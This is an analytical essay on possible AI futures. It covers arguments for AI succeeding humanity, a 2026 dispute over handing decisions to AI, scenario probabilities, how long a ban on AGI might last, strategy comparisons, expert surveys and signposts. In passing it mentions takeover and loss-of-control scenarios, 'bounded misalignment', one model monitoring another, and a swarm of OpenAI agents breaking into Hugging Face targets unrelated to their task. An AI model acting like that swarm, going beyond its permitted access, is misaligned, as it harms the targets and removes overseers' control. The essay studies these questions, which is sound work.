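Some people would welcome AI as humanity's successor. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as our descendants in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should plan for succession rather than fear it. If AIs can be conscious and live good lives, an impartial ethics gives no obvious reason to prefer biological minds. Every generation also gives way to another whose values it might dislike. A medieval monk would be appalled by modern Europe, but few modern Europeans think he should have been able to prevent it.

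These arguments are stronger for a slow, peaceful handover than for a takeover, which would kill people who want to live. They also depend on facts that nobody has established. If AI systems aren't conscious, the result would be Bostrom's "Disneyland without children". Children get much of their nature and upbringing from their parents, whereas an AI might share far less with us than the monk does. A mistake would be permanent, so even someone who finds a handover attractive has a reason to wait.

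A milder position is that people should stay alive and comfortable but let AI make the important decisions. Davidson is sympathetic to this, provided that the AI really is aligned. He says that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to something better could be a grave mistake. However, it would be difficult to know whether the AI is aligned before the handover, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse.

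This question became a public dispute in November 2026. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

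Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sensible, but an AI can end up governing by completing enough individual tasks, such as deciding claims for disability benefit. If it decides ten million claims under rules that no official has time to review, it is making policy.

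## How likely is each scenario?

Anyone who puts probabilities on the five classes of scenario has to avoid overrating futures that are easy to picture and underrating those that sound strange. For example, it is easy to picture an AI deciding ten million benefit claims that no official reads, but that alone does not make it likely.

### Vivid stories and unfamiliar ones

In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, an accident leads to a treaty that the United States and China both sign and secretly break. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an accident that frightens governments without destroying them, a 30% chance that it then produces a treaty, a 60% chance that both countries sign it, and a 50% chance that both then cheat. The whole scenario has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.6%.

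Adding details to a scenario can make it more convincing, because they explain how one event leads to the next, but each detail also makes the scenario less probable. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it the conjunction fallacy. For example, a ban of any kind must be at least as likely as a ban that governments sign after an accident and then break, since they might also agree to one without an accident, or sign one and obey it.

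*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns policymakers about "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. Scenario writers often don't choose the most likely futures. The Centre for Future Generations picked its five scenarios partly to provoke thought, and RAND picked its eight for their impact.

Even a scenario meant as a forecast can mislead. *AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, and 2027 was its writers' most likely single year for AGI when they published it. But their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that they later made more prominent because readers had misunderstood. If 2027 had a 15% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the most likely year, but there would still be an 85% chance that AGI didn't arrive then.

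The economist Thomas Schelling warned of the opposite mistake. Pavel and colleagues quote his remark that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has seriously considered looks strange, so people think it improbable and see no need to consider it. Schelling was writing about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. In the passage reproduced in *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he says the attack was a long shot for Japan, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack hardly looked reckless. For example, if war had a 10% chance and the attack a 40% chance given war, the attack had a 4% chance overall, but a planner who could see war coming should have raised that to 40%.

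Schelling adds that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target", since Japan would have called off the attack if the American fleet hadn't been there. A giant data centre that a government builds to deter its rivals might also become a target.

Policymakers could see many of the trends behind past shocks, but they mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which upended the Biden administration's hopes for a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow.

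The two warnings are compatible. Stories help forecasters find routes they have missed, but the probabilities belong to the classes, each of which many different stories could produce. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, applies this to bad outcomes, including misuse, loss of control, rule by a few people and a shift of power to authoritarian states. Its guess is that if AI turns out badly, the likeliest reason is a "hot mess" of many causes with no single decisive event. That is plausible, because ten dull routes with a 3% chance each can together be much likelier than one dramatic route with a 5% chance. However, a catch-all category always starts out likelier than a specific one because it rules out so little.

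### How one scenario leads to another

A forecast for a class also needs a date, because the world may pass through several classes. Some of the likelier transitions are these:

| From | What happens | To |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant first mover | The leader forbids every other project | A ban that binds everyone except the leader |
| A free market in AI | A disaster frightens governments | A ban, or a takeover of the companies by the state |
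| Throttling | A government or company decides that its rivals are cheating | A race, which one developer or several may win |
| Decentralised control | Competitors replace their staff, then their managers | Human obsolescence |
| Ban | The treaty collapses | A race, perhaps with far more chips than before |
| Ban | Researchers learn how to build AGI safely | AGI under international control |

All of these starting points can end, including a first mover's dominance if rivals catch up before it is secure. Human extinction is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that can't be left. A world dictatorship might be another if AI did its policing and soldiering, and so might the last stage of human obsolescence, when nobody can change what the AI systems do. The first stage of obsolescence could still end, since voters whose labour nobody needs could still pass laws.

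### How long a ban might last

If a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving n years is 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% over 20 years. The table shows how quickly small yearly risks add up.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |

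The longer the period considered, the more likely it is that a temporary scenario will have given way to a permanent one. Suppose that in any year when AGI is banned, slowed or under decentralised control, the world has a 1% chance of falling into a state that is both terrible and permanent. Convergence Analysis calculates that a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe becomes about 63% over a century, and after 300 years it is 95%. Moving between bans, slowdowns and free markets doesn't change these figures as long as the yearly risk stays the same.

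This argument depends on several assumptions, and each of them could be wrong.

A ban might become more stable over time, as inspectors gain experience and companies stop planning for its repeal. If the yearly chance of collapse starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the ban has a 64% chance of lasting 20 years and a 60% chance of lasting for ever. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends looking for arrangements under which the risk keeps falling, though it accepts that a less durable one might be worth having first to gain time. The risk could also rise, because better algorithms would make cheating easier every year. A ban on AI would therefore be harder to maintain than a ban on battleships.

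A ban could also end well. Suppose the 5% annual chance of the ban ending consists of a 3% chance that it collapses and a 2% chance that researchers solve the safety problems and governments lift it on purpose. After 20 years, there is a 36% chance that the ban is still in force, a 38% chance that it has collapsed and a 26% chance that it has succeeded. In the long run, it succeeds 40% of the time. So a short ban can still succeed, and the ratio of good endings to bad ones matters more than how long the ban lasts.

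Nobody knows the yearly risk that a ban will end, and this uncertainty raises its chance of lasting. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the chance of lasting 20 years rises from 36% to 48%, and the chance of lasting a century from 0.6% to 18%. This is because a ban that has already survived for decades probably has the lower yearly risk.

Finally, an outcome that looks permanent may still end. A dictatorship with a 0.5% chance of falling each year would eventually fall, though it would have an even chance of lasting 138 years, which would be terrible for the people living under it.

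### What is desirable and what is feasible

Even a government that knew these probabilities would have to decide which scenario to aim for. A comparison published in 2024 covers three strategies. Under cooperative development, regulators keep trustworthy developers ahead, and many aligned systems help defend against dangerous ones. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance takes control of its AI laboratories and tries to win the race. Under a global moratorium, governments slow or stop frontier development everywhere. If they worked, cooperative development would lead to something like decentralised control, strategic advantage to a dominant first mover and a moratorium to throttling or a ban.

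Which scenario is best depends on how soon AI could replace a remote worker in any economically or scientifically important task, and on how hard alignment is. Alignment is "easy" if present training methods are good enough, "moderate" if experimental methods, such as inspecting a model's internal workings, would be enough, and "hard" if it needs fundamentally new ideas or can't be solved.

| Time left | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Hard alignment |
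|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, or in some cases strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If alignment is hard and time is short, it makes no difference who builds AGI first, because nobody could control it. If AGI is only two or three years away, a moratorium becomes attractive even if alignment is easy, since society would have no time to prepare for misuse or war. If AGI is decades away, cooperation is best whether alignment is easy or hard, because researchers may find new methods and people get the benefits of AI while they wait.

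The table treats all three strategies as equally feasible. The comparison ranks feasibility separately, with cooperative development the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. Governments can switch from cooperation to either of the other strategies, but an arms race is very hard to call off.

A simple calculation shows why desirability and feasibility have to be assessed separately. Suppose a moratorium would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points but campaigners have only a 10% chance of getting one, while cooperative development would cut it by 6 points and has a 50% chance. Pursuing the moratorium would cut the risk by an expected 2 points, and pursuing cooperation by 3. If a failed moratorium slowed only careful developers and so added 1 point of risk, the moratorium's expected reduction would fall to 1.1 points. With a 20% chance of success, it would be 3.2 points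 even after counting the risk from failure, slightly more than cooperation's.

The comparison covers periods from about three years to more than thirty, but the bottom row of the table deserves much less weight now than it did in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, though he adds that they might not. Even readers who find this much too fast have reason to look mainly at the top two rows.

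The evidence on alignment is mixed. The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up* describes present faults as "bounded misalignment", in which a model misreads its task or pursues it by forbidden means but doesn't secretly work towards a goal of its own. If so, developers can use one model to monitor another, because the two won't conspire. The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face only partly fits this description, because some of their targets had nothing to do with their task. "Moderate" seems a fair guess for today's systems, though it may not hold for much stronger ones.

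Cooperative development is still the preferred strategy in most of the table's cases with five to twenty years left. With fewer than five, only strategic advantage and a moratorium remain, the two strategies rated hardest to enact in the comparison. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence makes strategic advantage less desirable than it appears in the table, because a lead in AI may not bring the security that would justify the race. The comparison also groups slowing with stopping, although slowing has become much more feasible. Neither Washington nor Beijing supports a worldwide halt, but two leading developers have delayed their own work, and legislators in Congress and California have drafted limits. A national slowdown with some international inspection is now a separate option.

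*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different test, arguing that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it and rival powers are stable enough for anyone to build such a world. Each condition depends on the other. A race for advantage puts stability at risk, and cooperation among competing companies could still leave people without meaningful agency if it gradually made them obsolete.

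### What if AI stalls or spreads slowly?

The five classes may not matter for decades if AI stops improving before it becomes AGI, or if it keeps improving while society changes slowly.

A stall in AI progress looks less likely than it did two years ago. In the slow-progress scenario that the Centre for Future Generations published in 2025, agents struggle with long-term planning, get sidetracked online and remain slow and expensive. By November 2026, public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and the pace of improvement was still increasing. Progress could still plateau if chips, electricity or ideas ran short, but the main measures show no sign of this yet.

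The case for slow change is much stronger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, each with its own speed limit, and conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They offer this as a median outcome and give no probabilities. If it is the median, there is about a 50% chance of faster change, so even people who accept their view have good reason to prepare for the other classes.

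Fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had moved towards this view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive GPT-6 is not enough reason to abandon it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether it is right.

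In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than plateau. They call AI transformative, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to find out whether the trials can be made faster too.

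They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading agents. This is important evidence because the feedback loop behind a first mover's lead needs good research judgement as well as good code. However, METR found that AI has probably caused most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Both findings can be true if people choose the research questions and AI does most of the work of answering them.

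The economic figures for 2026 fit slow diffusion fairly well. American output per hour was rising at an ordinary rate, and call centres had lost about 5% of their jobs. But diffusion isn't equally slow everywhere. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and replace old software, whereas an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. Armies and intelligence agencies may also adopt AI quickly if they are frightened enough. Slow diffusion could therefore delay human obsolescence for decades but do very little to prevent a dominant first mover or a catastrophic cyberattack.

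### What surveys and forecasts can tell us

Most expert surveys cover when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, but include little about who will control it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to the five classes, with a question about when people should build AGI. Of those who answered, 7% chose never, 42% eventually but not soon, 28% soon and 23% as fast as possible. Roughly half therefore wanted a ban or a long delay, but these preferences don't show what the respondents thought would happen.

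The sample is also weak. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about one in ten. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme Field belonged to. Even a random sample of 111 would give the 42% a margin of error of about nine points, and people who answer an email about AI safety are unlikely to be a random sample. The survey also defined AGI as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists, which is a higher bar than usual.

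Field's survey is also old. Its respondents answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026, and many might answer differently now. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. Forecast dates in larger surveys have also become much earlier. Field cites one by the research group AI Impacts in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061 and about 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Pavel and colleagues cite another, published in January 2024, in which respondents gave an even chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047.

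Experts' answers also shift with the wording of the question. Convergence Analysis quotes the researchers who ran one large survey as saying that its respondents "are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions asked.

Professional forecasters haven't done much better. One analysis found that predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the website Metaculus, only narrowly beat chance. An earlier analysis of other AI questions was more favourable, giving the forecasters a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. This score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, so 0 is perfect and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25.

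The Forecasting Research Institute had experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting other subjects, debate the risk of human extinction for months, with rewards for persuading each other. The experts began with much higher estimates of the risk from AI, and the two groups never converged. If well-informed people can't agree on how likely AI is to cause extinction, a precise probability for decentralised control deserves little trust.

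### A rough ranking and the signs that would change it

The classes of scenario can still be ranked roughly for the next five years. Short periods of throttling are close to certain, because they have already happened, but a delay of several years is much less likely. If AGI arrives in that time, control by a handful of companies and states seems most likely, because the leading developers are close together now and nuclear weapons protect the strongest states. Lasting dominance by a first mover is less likely, but it is harder to rule out than it was a year ago because there is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. A worldwide ban is unlikely without a disaster. Complete human obsolescence is unlikely by 2031, but it would rank higher in a forecast for 2060, because decentralised control can turn into it.

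This order should change as new evidence arrives. RAND has long used a method in which planners write down the assumptions behind a plan or scenario and then look for "signposts" that an assumption is failing. The table applies this method to the five classes of scenario and to slow diffusion.

| Class | Signs that would raise its probability | Signs that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The United States and China count their large chip clusters and admit each other's inspectors | Models that can do AI research run on a few dozen chips |
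| Throttling | A law limits computing power for AI research, and outside auditors confirm that companies obey | Companies drop their own delays when a rival releases a better model |
| Dominant first mover | One developer's lead, measured in months, grows over several generations of models | Rivals repeat the leader's secret discoveries within months |
| Decentralised control | Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, and more countries make advanced chips | Leading developers merge, or a government takes them over |
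| Human obsolescence | Output per hour surges while wages fall, and officials almost never overrule AI advice | Wages keep up with output, and courts enforce laws that reserve decisions for people |
| Slow diffusion | Expert reviewers keep rejecting AI agents' research, and firms that adopt AI gain little | Agents' papers pass expert review, and drug trials become much shorter |

A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose a forecaster gives a lasting first mover a 10% chance, then sees the leader pull ahead in a way that is three times as likely if the lead will last. Her odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the sign were equally likely either way, she should stay at 10%, however dramatic it was.

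Some of the most striking signs will fit more than one scenario. If a leading company stopped releasing new models, it might be slowing down for safety, or it might be keeping its best AI for itself to pull ahead. Outsiders could tell the difference only if they knew what the company was using its chips for.
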